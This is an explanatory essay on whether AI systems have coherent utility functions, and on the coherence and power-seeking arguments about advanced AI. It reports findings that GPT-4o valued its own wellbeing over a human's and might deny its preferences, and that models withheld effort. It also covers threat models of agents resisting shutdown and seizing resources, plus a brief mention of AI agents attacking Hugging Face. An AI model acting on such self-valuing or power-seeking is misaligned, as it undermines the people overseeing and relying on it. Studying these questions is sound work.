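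Mazeika and colleagues added lotteries such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They fitted a utility to each lottery as if it were another outcome, then compared that utility with the lottery's expected utility. The average difference between the two was smaller for models with higher MMLU scores, with a correlation of −0.87. It also shrank with capability when the model had to work out the probabilities itself, as when comparing a Democratic win in the 2028 presidential election with wins by individual candidates. More capable models thus come closer to maximizing expected utility in their answers, but they don't do so exactly.

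Another test measured whether models value a means by the outcomes it is likely to lead to. In one of its 20 small scenarios, Bob can work hard for a promotion, with a 70 percent chance of getting it and a 30 percent chance of burning out. If he doesn't work hard, the chances are 20 and 80 percent. When promotion is worth 1 and burnout 0, working hard should be worth 0.7 and not working hard 0.2.

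The utilities of more capable models fitted this kind of pattern better. The good fit wasn't automatic, since it became much worse when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely. Still, a system that had learned from many stories about promotions might rank hard work highly without being able to plan how to get promoted.

### Exchange rates

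To compare goods, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different quantities of each and fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

to the utilities of N units, with a separate a and b for each good. This is closer to a tradeoff weight, since two numbers cover every quantity.

If two goods have the same a, one unit of the second is worth e^((b₂ − b₁)/a) units of the first, however many units there are. If their a's differ, the rate changes with the quantity. For example, if the first good's curve is ln N and the second's is 0.9 ln N + 2.3, one unit of the second is worth ten of the first, but 1,000 units of the second are worth only about 5,000 of the first.

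By this method, GPT-4o's answers implied an exchange rate of roughly ten lives in the United States for one life in Japan. They also implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues call such rates morally concerning and add that the model may deny having these preferences if asked directly. They excluded goods whose curves fitted badly.

The logarithm makes the rates sensitive to small errors. Raising b by δ for one good changes its rate against the others by a factor of e^(δ/a). The utilities in these experiments run from about −3 to 3. If a is 0.5, a shift of 0.35 in b doubles the rate and a shift of 1.15 multiplies it by ten. A change in wording could therefore move a rate from 10:1 to 1:1 while leaving most of the ranking intact.

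### Wording, order and forced choice

The question is which state of the world is better, but it doesn't specify what happens to the option the model turns down. Suppose the options are "a child recovers from a serious illness" and "you receive a kayak". Because children recover every day and free kayaks are rare, a model that treats the options as two pieces of news might pick the kayak. That choice wouldn't show that the model would let a child die to get a kayak. Stating in each option what happens to both the child and the kayak would remove this ambiguity.

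Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, which is that their prompts don't set a common baseline. For example, a model that assumes cancer has already been cured might assign little value to news of a cure. They report that this distorts their results little in practice.

They also tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with changes that shouldn't matter. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, rephrased the request, relabeled the options and put the questions after long, unrelated software logs. The utilities from different versions correlated strongly. This is stronger evidence for the ranking than for the exchange rates. If the utilities have a standard deviation of 1, even a correlation of 0.95 leaves a typical discrepancy of about 0.3 per outcome, which changes an exchange rate by a factor of about 1.8 when a = 0.5.

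Option order can also affect the answer. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car in both. They conclude that the model always answers "A" when it is indifferent but has to choose. Averaging over both orders turns those answers into a 50/50 split, which made the fitted utilities predict held-out choices markedly better across many models.

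This is a good defense of the averaging, but true indifference requires more. If an agent is indifferent between the car and $3,000, and prefers $3,500 to $3,000, it should also prefer $3,500 to the car. If GPT-4o still answered "A" in both orders when choosing between the car and $3,500, no single utility for the car would fit. Its preferences would then have a gap, a range of sums that it neither prefers to the car nor values equally. A forced choice can hide such gaps because the model cannot decline to compare the options.

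### One model, several rankings

A coherent set of answers may also belong to a role that the model is playing. Mazeika and colleagues told Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that it was a particular politician and then asked for its preferences. The utilities it gave as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those it gave as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and 0.13 with those it gave as Donald Trump.

One sentence in the prompt thus replaced one set of utilities with another. The answers the model gave as Sanders do not show that it pursues Sanders's goals. Its answers without an assigned role might likewise describe the assistant it was trained to play, or opinions common in its training text. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more similar utilities, and suggest that overlapping training data is the cause.

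In the 2026 study *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, a model's deployment context shifted its ranking of countries. The software logs had no such effect, perhaps because they had nothing to do with the choices. The study also includes "no change" among its outcomes and gives it a utility of zero in every context, which supplies the common baseline missing from the earlier prompts. If every context needs its own utilities, the claim that the model maximizes a utility function becomes weaker, as it did for the driver whose weights differed between work and holidays.

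### Budget choices

Economists have tested whether language models choose consistently, as they have with shoppers. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) gave four models a typical task, in which the model divides 100 points between two accounts that convert points into money at different rates, then receives the money from one account picked at random. The test is whether the model's choices over 25 rounds with different rates satisfy GARP, the axiom that rules out cycles of revealed preference.

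Chen and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on GPT-3.5 in 2023, with choices about risk, time, sharing with others and food. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the model's average score on Afriat's index exceeded 0.997 out of 1 in all four areas. People scored lower in comparable experiments.

A program that always puts 50 points in each account gets a perfect index without looking at the rates. With p points in the first account and conversion rates r and s, the payoffs are rp and s(100 − p). Their product is rs × p(100 − p), which is largest at p = 50 whatever r and s are. The program's choices therefore maximize the product of the two payoffs, so its index is exactly 1. A high index shows that a system's choices are consistent with one another, but not whether the system weighed anything to make them.

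*Revealed Rationality* notes that Chen and colleagues' tests had enough power for their purposes but used only two goods and relatively few budgets. It also cites Wen (2025), who found that assigning roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" made models substantially less consistent with GARP. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the results of such tests "prompt-, model-, version-, and domain-sensitive".

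*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses a more recent method, which takes utilities directly from a model's internal scores. Before it produces a word, a language model gives each candidate a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. The paper treats the raw scores for the labels on a menu as utilities. Any scores for a single menu can be treated this way, just as any randomizing policy is optimal for some reward under an entropy bonus.

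The claim that a model maximizes utility gets its content from comparing the model's choices across menus. The study does this with six tests, including one for transitivity and one for whether adding an option changes the relative appeal of the others. It distinguishes coherence about economic content from invariance to economically irrelevant features. For example, a model could rank lotteries sensibly and still favor whichever one is listed first.

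### A credit-scoring formula

Suppose a bank ranks loan applicants with this formula:

score = 500 + 20 × (years of on-time payments) − 40 × (missed payments) − 2 × (percentage of credit limit in use).

In the formula, one missed payment always cancels two years of on-time payments. If we use the formula to choose between applicants, the choices never form a cycle and don't depend on the order in which we present the applicants. Someone who knew the three features could work out the weights from enough choices and predict the rest. The formula does at least as well as any language model on every measure of stability so far.

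Yet the formula pursues nothing. It doesn't look for better applicants or remind borrowers to pay. One could object that it pursues repayment, since it favors people who tend to repay. It might even score above zero for repayment on MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness, because assuming that it favors repayment would help predict its choices.

The objection looks weaker once conditions change. Suppose the bank's software starts recording missed payments in a new column and leaves the old one at zero. The formula still uses the old column, so it now gives high scores to people who have missed many payments. A loan officer who wanted the loans repaid would read the new column. The goal is the same as before, but identifying good borrowers now requires different data, and the formula can't adjust. The bank can rewrite the formula because the goal of repayment belongs to the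 bank.

Stable tradeoff weights can lead an agent to abandon its own plans. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices between money now and money later closely fit a hyperbolic curve, which discounts steeply at first and then more gently. Suppose an agent divides a sum by 1 + n if it arrives in n months. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in one month, which is worth $750 to it. But it prefers $1,500 in 13 months, worth about $107, to $1,000 in 12 months, worth about $77. If it applies the same rule a year later, it will take the $1,000 instead of waiting as planned.

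The weights still matter. If we connected the credit formula to a program that tries out advice on applicants and keeps whatever raises their scores, the combination would steer toward high scores, perhaps by telling people to move their debts somewhere the bank can't see. The search makes the combination goal-directed, and the weights determine its direction. A language model that controls software and can plan may be able to do the search itself, so its rankings could matter a great deal if they guide its plans.

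### Whether models work for what they prefer

Mazeika and colleagues tried to check this by asking open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum if it could save only one. The largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time, so the utilities predict answers in another format. But naming a painting to save from a hypothetical fire is closer to stating a preference than to acting on it.

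Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first repeated the original study's forced choices with seven newer models, asking about religions, animal species, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4 percent of held-out choices, so the stability extended to these newer models.

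They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of three language models judged 8,400 pairs of entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

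| Comparison | Share of wins for the first, ignoring ties |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for strong effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The results in the top row are indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The other rows show that the models could produce differences in quality and that the judges could detect them.

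The plea for effort improved the entries, although both versions of that prompt promised money for treatment at a children's hospital. Without the plea, the models had not been doing their best, even though a good outcome supposedly depended on winning. This counts against a reply that a defender of utility maximization might make, which is that a language model loses nothing by making an effort, so it would do its best for any outcome it considers good and a better prize couldn't improve its work.

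Another possible explanation is that the models didn't believe in the sponsor, or that they wanted to win but didn't know how to write better prose. The harmful outcomes did lower quality, so promised consequences can affect the work, although Zhou and Ackerman chose outcomes that models had probably been trained to avoid. They also cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. The link between ranking and behavior may therefore depend on the kind of behavior.

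### Changing the means

Zhou and Ackerman changed the reward and kept the task the same. To find out whether an agent pursues an outcome, we also need to change the means of reaching it while the outcome remains available.

Suppose a language model runs a medical warehouse's software. In forced choices, it favors supplying a northern clinic over a southern one, and its instructions mention neither clinic. On its screen, the left button sends a crate north and the right button sends one south. The model usually presses the left button, which could reflect a preference for the northern clinic or a habit of pressing the left button.

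| Change | If it pursues northern deliveries | If it has a habit |
|---|---|---|
| Swap what the buttons do | Presses the right button | Presses the left button |
| Disable the left button, but allow northern orders by form | Fills in the form | Ignores the form |
| Make both buttons send crates south | Stops favoring the left button | Presses the left button |

The model would have to know about each change, since no agent can respond to one it hasn't noticed. If the model passed the test, the researchers could measure how much it would do for the northern clinic by making the form longer, or by making each northern crate use up the supplies for several southern ones. Its choices would give an exchange rate based on actions. If that rate matched the one from the forced choices, and still matched after the researchers changed the software again, the questionnaire would have measured something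 the model pursues.

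## Whether coherence arguments predict scalar maximizers

Tests like the one in the warehouse need a system that already exists. Coherence arguments try to predict what highly capable AI systems will be like before anyone builds them, starting from the fact that inconsistent choices waste things the chooser wants. Their best-known proponent is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic for humanity. The argument has four steps:

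1. An agent whose preferences don't fit any expected utility function is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently capable agents don't pursue dominated strategies.
3. So the preferences of sufficiently capable agents fit some expected utility function.
4. Agents like that pursue outcomes in the world, so they will tend to gather resources and resist attempts to shut them down.

The third step follows from the first two, so critics have attacked the other three.

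### What the theorems establish

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems that writers on AI cite for step 1 and concluded that none of them proves it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's derive a utility function from a list of axioms, and neither involves dominated strategies. "Dutch book" arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But these arguments restrict only beliefs, and step 1 is about preferences.

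The complete class theorem comes closer. It states that a policy for acting on observations avoids domination if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities that give every possible situation a nonzero chance. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Thornley traces step 1 to a 2007 paper in which Steve Omohundro claimed to derive expected utility theory from an agent's lack of vulnerabilities. Thornley finds that Omohundro overlooks completeness, the axiom that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The omission matters because Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the other three axioms all assume completeness. If capable agents can have incomplete preferences, those arguments don't apply to them.

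One commenter replied that the cited theorems are real, that they clearly concern a kind of coherence, and that completeness seems quite reasonable. The first two points are mostly about what to call the theorems. The main disagreement is about completeness, because step 1 fails if an agent can have incomplete preferences and still avoid dominated strategies.

### A robot with two objectives

Suppose a courier robot wants to make many deliveries and break few things. It prefers one plan to another only if the first is at least as good on both counts and better on one. Let (10, 2) be a plan with ten deliveries and two breakages. The robot prefers (10, 2) to (9, 2), but it has no preference between (6, 0) and either of those plans.

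This is a preferential gap, in Thornley's term, rather than indifference, because adding an extra delivery to one option doesn't create a preference. In his example, someone can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album, and still can't when the egg comes with an extra dollar.

Gaps seem to make the robot vulnerable to a money pump, as Ruth Chang suggested in 1997. Suppose the robot starts with (10, 2) and someone offers to exchange it for (6, 0). The robot doesn't prefer (10, 2) to (6, 0), so it may accept. It may also accept a second offer, to exchange (6, 0) for (9, 2). It would then have a worse plan than the one it started with.

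Thornley points out that the robot's preferences didn't force it to accept both offers. It can follow a simple policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up (10, 2) for (6, 0), it refuses (9, 2) because it is worse than (10, 2).

He also proves that this policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can reason backward from the last one. Suppose the agent turns down A and then faces a choice between B and C. The policy would conflict with the agent's preferences if it ruled out B for being worse than A and the agent preferred B to C. But then C would also be worse than A, so an agent that foresaw this choice would not have turned down A.

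The robot needs no tradeoff weights to do this. If chance plays no part, it can list every result it could reach, cross out any that another result beats, and aim for one of the rest. At least one always remains, because "no worse on either count and better on one" can't go around in a circle. The robot is free to choose among the remaining results however it likes. Suppose it sticks with its current plan unless it has to cross that plan out:

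- On Monday its plan is (9, 2). It declines (7, 0), which would avoid two breakages at a cost of two deliveries.
- On Tuesday its plan is (6, 0). It declines (10, 2), which would add four deliveries at a cost of two breakages.

Fixed weights fit Monday's choice only if a breakage counts for no more than one delivery, and Tuesday's only if it counts for at least two. No positive weights fit both, yet the robot didn't follow a dominated strategy on either day. A single choice can also be undominated even though no nonnegative weights favor it, as when the driver took the back road.

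A defender of step 1 can reply by adding up the two days. If the robot cares about its totals, and knew on Monday what Tuesday's offer would be, it had four strategies:

| Monday | Tuesday | Total | Deliveries that a breakage must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Keep | (15, 2) | No value fits |
| Keep | Exchange | (19, 4) | At most 1 |
| Exchange | Exchange | (17, 2) | Between 1 and 2 |
| Exchange | Keep | (13, 0) | At least 2 |

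The robot chose the strategy in the top row, which makes two fewer deliveries than the one in the third row. Each of the other three strategies is consistent with some set of fixed weights. When many small choices contribute to the same totals, any strategy that departs far from fixed weights will be dominated.

This is a good reply, but it depends on the robot adding up results from both days. If Monday's breakages and Tuesday's deliveries affect different customers, the robot might not treat one customer's gain as making up for another's loss. The reply also depends on the robot being able to foresee Tuesday's offer. If it couldn't, Thornley would blame the loss on its ignorance, not its preferences. Even a robot with perfect foresight could choose any of the last three rows. Avoiding waste therefore pushes an agent toward consistent rates of exchange between things it adds together and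 can plan for, which is much less than a utility function over everything.

### Whether capable agents avoid waste

Gustafsson wants to show that rational agents ought to obey the axioms. Step 2 is a prediction about machines, so it depends on something making them comply, which Yudkowsky argues is optimization. If a failure is so simple that humans can predict it, and a better alternative takes little computation to find, then a strong and general enough optimization process should remove it. He concludes that we shouldn't expect to predict any particular incoherence in a highly optimized agent.

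Rohin Shah accepts a version of this, arguing that if we could spot the failure, a superintelligent agent could too. He adds that the agent might leave a failure in place because fixing it would take more resources than it saves, but then we wouldn't be able to find a way to exploit it.

An agent can also stop the losses without becoming coherent. A commenter in a later discussion suggested that a creature facing one money pump might adopt a simple fix for it, which would remove the pressure to change anything else. For example, the fruit trader could refuse to make more than two exchanges a day with the same person. Its preferences would still form a cycle, but no single person could lead it through the whole cycle in a day.

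In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) assumes that agents maximize expected utility, but doubts that optimization would eliminate every agent that doesn't. Humans are some evidence for his doubt, since evolution has shaped them for a long time and many still violate expected utility theory by making Allais's choices.

### From a utility function to a goal

Thornley says that some agents don't fit any expected utility function, while Shah's objection to step 4 is that every agent fits one. Both can be right because Thornley is talking about preferences between fixed options and Shah is talking about behavior. Shah also lets utility depend on whole histories, so the indicator function from earlier fits any policy.

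The four-step argument has a problem if it switches between these meanings. If utility is defined over whole histories, step 3 is true, but it also holds for the robot that only twitches, so step 4 doesn't follow. If utility is defined over later states of the world, step 4 is much more plausible, but steps 1 and 2 no longer support step 3, because an agent can avoid every strategy that is dominated according to its own preferences and still care about how things happen.

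Shah's 2018 post discusses two examples, the twitching robot and an agent that always picks the option labeled "A". There is no clear way to exploit either, and it's hard to see what exploiting them would mean. He thinks such an agent could in principle be intelligent, since part of it might predict the future very accurately without affecting its actions. Shah agrees that nobody would build this, but that follows from what people want to build, not from any theorem about preferences.

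He later argued that if the case for AI risk is sound, it should also hold in a universe without chance, where an AI could predict everything perfectly. Three of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms would matter little there, and the theorem would require only that the AI rank outcomes transitively. It would be strange if such a ranking alone made a machine dangerous.

The same gap affects the worry that a slightly wrong utility function would be disastrous. Suppose a function gives 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to the rest, but mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. Maximizing this slightly wrong function would lead to nothing worse than a stubbed toe. The worry is much more serious for a function that is wrong about a broad concept, such as whether people care if their experiences are real. Shah thinks such functions are a special group, and that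 the worry is really about agents with goals.

Shah thinks people will probably build goal-directed agents, but he objects that coherence arguments alone can't support that prediction. He doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be safe.

### Coherence for agents that already have goals

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, agreed with Shah about the theorems but doubted that Yudkowsky had ever claimed otherwise. On Kosoy's reading, Yudkowsky argues only that if an agent is goal-directed, it must maximize expected utility, so expected utility is the right mathematics for studying such agents. Yudkowsky's exposition supports this reading. He writes that pure logic can't prove that all apples have the same utility, because an agent may prefer particular apples. We can ask whether an agent's tradeoffs waste anything it wants only after it has stated its preferences.

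Shah replied that it matters little whether Yudkowsky made the stronger claim, since readers of his talks and posts come to believe it. Shah and Kosoy don't disagree much about the logic. In Kosoy's reading, step 4 isn't a conclusion, because the argument assumes from the start that the agent has goals. Kosoy adds that even the conditional claim has little content until someone restricts the utility functions, and would like researchers to look for a better setting than the one von Neumann and Morgenstern used.

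Shah and Kosoy disagree about whether an intelligent planner must have goals of its own. Shah's example is Google Maps, which finds routes to where people want to go without trying to gain resources or protect itself. Kosoy thinks the example is irrelevant because Google Maps works only within a map that people gave it. A generally intelligent agent would have to build its own model of the world, and any good enough model would show that resources and survival are useful. Kosoy also thinks it makes little difference whether a person or the machine carries out the plan, since a person who blindly follows a plan they can't understand is just an extension of the machine.

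Kosoy's argument shows that a general planner would know that resources are useful. Whether it pursues them depends on how it searches for and evaluates plans. A planner that scores plans by how well they serve the user, and excludes any that give it more control, could know the value of resources without trying to acquire them. Kosoy could answer that such a planner would lose to an unrestricted one, but that would be a separate argument about competition between planners.

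### Whether real agents can be incoherent

Richard Ngo doubts that we can say what coherence means for an agent acting over time. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), he notes that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms apply to hypothetical preferences at a single moment, while Yudkowsky's claim is about observed behavior over a long period. He considers two ways to connect the axioms to such behavior.

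Under one definition of coherence, outcomes are states of the world at an instant, and the agent's choices must fit a fixed value for each state. Suppose an agent pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. It is incoherent by this definition, because it could have stayed put. Under the other definition, outcomes are complete histories of the universe. The agent may then simply prefer to make the round trip, and no sequence of choices is incoherent.

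Ngo finds the definition based on states both too strict and hard to apply. It would exclude the goal of writing a book that at least one person reads in each of the next thousand years, because the state of the world in any single year may not contain enough evidence to show whether this has happened. Yet the goal isn't irrational. The definition is hard to apply because the agent that goes back to San Francisco remembers the trip, so it never really returns to the same state.

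No axiom stops an agent from caring a great deal about whether it has already refused an offer. We usually ignore such details, so if someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we say they changed their mind. Ngo concludes that "sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent" has content only relative to the features that people consider important, and that the standard arguments don't require an agent to care about those features. He prefers to talk about goal-directedness, which is openly a matter of judgment. He has since lost confidence in the two definitions but still stands by the broad point.

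His objection is strongest against a claim about every possible agent. If we specify in advance which features matter, such as the agent's money and its city, the round trip is incoherent for an agent that cares only about those features. But we need evidence that the agent cares about nothing else.

### A pressure toward goals

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that Shah's objection is weaker than it seems. Every behavior is possible for some coherent agent, but that doesn't make every behavior equally likely. An agent may also be incoherent even if an outside observer can find a utility function that fits its behavior, because its actual preferences may conflict with each other.

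In one of her examples, a couple sits in each of two cars parked in driveways. One couple is enjoying the time together. The other can't agree on whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, so neither will let the car leave. Both cars stay parked, but the second is more likely to drive off once its couple settles the argument.

In her AI example, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for evenings alone, $1 more than for the original membership. An observer could say that the assistant likes accepting offers. But if it really wants its user to have money and a good membership, and weighs these differently in different comparisons, it has a reason to change. So do its developers, and a more consistent assistant might take its customers.

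Grace thinks such changes will usually make an agent more goal-directed in Shah's intuitive sense. She expects the agent's preferences to stay close to what they were, with fewer conflicts among them. If it was undecided about buying a red ball at any price from 10 to 15 blue balls, it will probably settle on a price of about 12, and it probably won't start wanting one exact sequence of red and blue balls. An agent that stops working against itself also has more effect on the world, as a company does when it stops replacing its chief executive and reversing its plans.

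Grace qualifies this argument. An agent that always values a red ball at 15 blue balls on Tuesdays and 10 on other days isn't in conflict with itself, so it has no internal reason to change. Its owner might still change it after it pays $15 on a Tuesday for a ball the owner wouldn't have bought for $13. An agent without anything like preferences may face no pressure to change. Grace also doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is.

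Ngo commented on her essay, objecting that she hadn't explained what preferences are apart from behavior. He compared expected utility to the health points in video games, where a character dies when its points run out. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die of their injuries, but nobody has health points the way a game character does. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that it would be a great advance if an argument showed that doctors should use health points to decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed that they might help with that decision, but worried that someone would then try to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible, without understanding how a liver works.

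The gym example partly answers Ngo, because we can recognize the assistant's wasted dollar without a complete theory of preferences. But we can do so because we know from the story what the assistant wants. For a real system, we would have to find that out by using tests like those for the warehouse model or by examining its internals.

Shah and Grace ended up close to agreement. Grace proposed separating the claim that intelligent systems will have at least weak goals from the claim that weak goals tend to become strong ones. Shah accepted the distinction and said he objected to deriving the first claim from mathematics. He thought Grace's argument for the second made sense, though neither of them knew how large the effect would be. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) similarly concludes that the arguments suggest some pressure toward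 coherence, and arguably toward goals, in systems that already have minimal goal-directedness.

### Training on later outcomes

In 2026 Yudkowsky commented under Shah's post that the objection had missed the point of the original argument. He gave the example of an agent like the fruit trader. He argued that if an AI learns by trial and error in almost any environment that scores later outcomes, strategies that go in circles will score lower, so training will remove them. He said natural selection did the same to animals, which is why they mostly act as if they had ranked desires. He rejected the objection that an agent might have an overwhelming preference for a history full of circular trades, because training would remove that preference. He added that this is why AI agents succeeded in attacking the AI company Hugging Face, and that they might otherwise have been too incoherent to do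 it.

A commenter replied that the argument must show both that the agent cares about outcomes and that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will behave dangerously. Shah's point was that the second isn't enough without the first. Yudkowsky's point about training supports the first well, but it is a premise about how people train AI. The commenter agreed that developers already train models this way, and expected powerful future systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But no theorem guarantees this, and the commenter thought the gap was important for anyone trying to make AI safe.

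Part of the dispute was over what "coherence arguments" means. Another participant said the term has always covered a wide range of reasoning, including Yudkowsky's point about training, and that critics keep narrowing it to something easy to refute. The reply was that a prediction about what developers will do is a different kind of claim from one about how effective agents must behave. Whichever usage is right, the prediction about developers could be false even though the theorems are true.

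The first commenter showed how much depends on what agents care about by imagining a class of unruly high school students with a pretend stock market. The students all want the prices on the screen to show funny numbers, such as 69 or 666, and none of them cares about finishing with a lot of fake money. The market would be full of easy profits that nobody took, so an argument that assumes traders want money would fail.

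The rebuttal was that these students would soon run out of money. Suppose a share normally sells for $60, and a student with $900 keeps buying at $69 and selling at $60 to put the number on the screen. Each time, the student loses $9 to whoever takes the other side, so the money runs out after about 100 rounds. Even if nobody set out to get rich, random differences between the students would leave most of the money with those whose trades were consistent, and they would then dominate the market.

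This shows that selection can favor coherence without anyone wanting it, though whether it does depends on the rules of the game. If the teacher gave everyone a fresh $900 each morning, losses wouldn't accumulate and the students could keep chasing funny numbers all year. The commenter granted part of the rebuttal but said that whether an AI will care almost only about outcomes is the point in dispute.

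Training can remove a preference about histories only if acting on it lowers the grade. If the fruit trader's grade depends on its final fruit and cents, training will discourage going around the cycle, because the trader loses three cents each time. But suppose the trader also refuses to deal with anyone who has lied to it. If it never meets a liar in training, or can always get the same prices from an honest seller, the refusal doesn't lower its grade, so training won't remove it. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore convincing for wasteful preferences that lower the grade during training, but weaker for harmless ones that don't affect it. The argument also leaves open how the agent will act on those harmless preferences later, when they may leave it worse off.

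### Which utility functions are likely

Even if an AI maximizes expected utility over final outcomes, whether it will seek power depends on its utility function. Omohundro and others have argued that most goals give an agent reason to gain resources and stay in operation. Tarsney tries to make this precise by treating the agent's utility function as a random draw. The draw must not favor any outcome in advance or rule out any range of utilities, and it must have no chance of producing a constant function.

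He counts one position as more powerful than another if the agent can bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes from it. In the simplest case, the stronger position offers every lottery the weaker one does, plus some others. A random agent is then more likely than not to choose the stronger position, because the additional lotteries can't make its best option worse and might make it better. If they let the agent shift a little probability toward any outcome it likes, the agent is practically certain to choose the stronger position. It might even take a small risk to reach that position.

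This gives some support to Omohundro's claims. Surviving is usually better than being destroyed, since an agent that survives could do nothing and get much the same result. Free information can't hurt, because the agent could ignore it. But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so it may be impossible to say which position is more powerful without knowing what the agent wants.

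A version of Tarsney's example with four possible outcomes shows why. An agent must choose between a veto and a boost. The veto lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The boost lets it give one outcome a probability of 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each.

| Utilities of the four outcomes | Expected utility with the veto | Expected utility with the boost |
|---|---|---|
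| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the veto, which lets it avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please prefers the boost, which makes the one good outcome more likely. If the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst 0, the veto is better exactly when the two middle outcomes average more than 0.5. A process that mostly produces easy-to-please agents will therefore lead to different choices from one that mostly produces hard-to-please agents. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict in every case what a random agent will prefer.

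The inputs to the utility function matter even more. Suppose the twitching robot has T seconds left and can spend them either locked in a closet or free to move among nine other rooms. If it gets a random utility for each final location, its favorite is equally likely to be any of the ten, so it chooses freedom with probability 9/10. Now suppose it gets a random utility for each sequence of actions instead. Each second it can twitch, stay still or turn its wheels, even if the closet door stops it from going anywhere. It therefore has 3ᵀ possible sequences in the closet and 3ᵀ outside, so it chooses freedom with probability only 1/2.

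Alex Turner's theorems about power-seeking assume random rewards for states of the world. They imply that most such rewards lead farsighted agents to keep many final states within reach, and that few favor twitching in place. If utilities are instead assigned to sequences of actions, twitching is as likely as any other behavior. We therefore can't predict what an agent with a "random" goal will do without specifying what the goal is about, such as states of the world or sequences of actions.

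Chess programs show that an agent's behavior can depend heavily on its options. As one of Shah's readers pointed out, they became far better than any human without trying to shut down other programs on the same computer to get more processing power. Another reader gave a hypothetical example of how one might learn to do so by accident. If a program searched so many positions that it used up the computer's memory, the operating system might close other programs to free some. The chess program could then search further and win more games, and training would reinforce this behavior. The program would gain resources without planning to, and without representing the other programs.

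Tarsney thinks power-seeking is easier to predict when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost every agent that maximizes expected utility would find such power attractive, unless it was already likely to get what it wanted or pursuing it would require large sacrifices. In a world with many strong competitors, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things, his results predict much less.

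He doesn't claim that real AI systems have goals that resemble random draws. Developers choose the tasks and how they are graded, and training might reliably produce agents that have little interest in power or that would use it well. To predict what such agents will do, we need evidence about which utility functions training tends to produce, beyond the fact that each agent has one.
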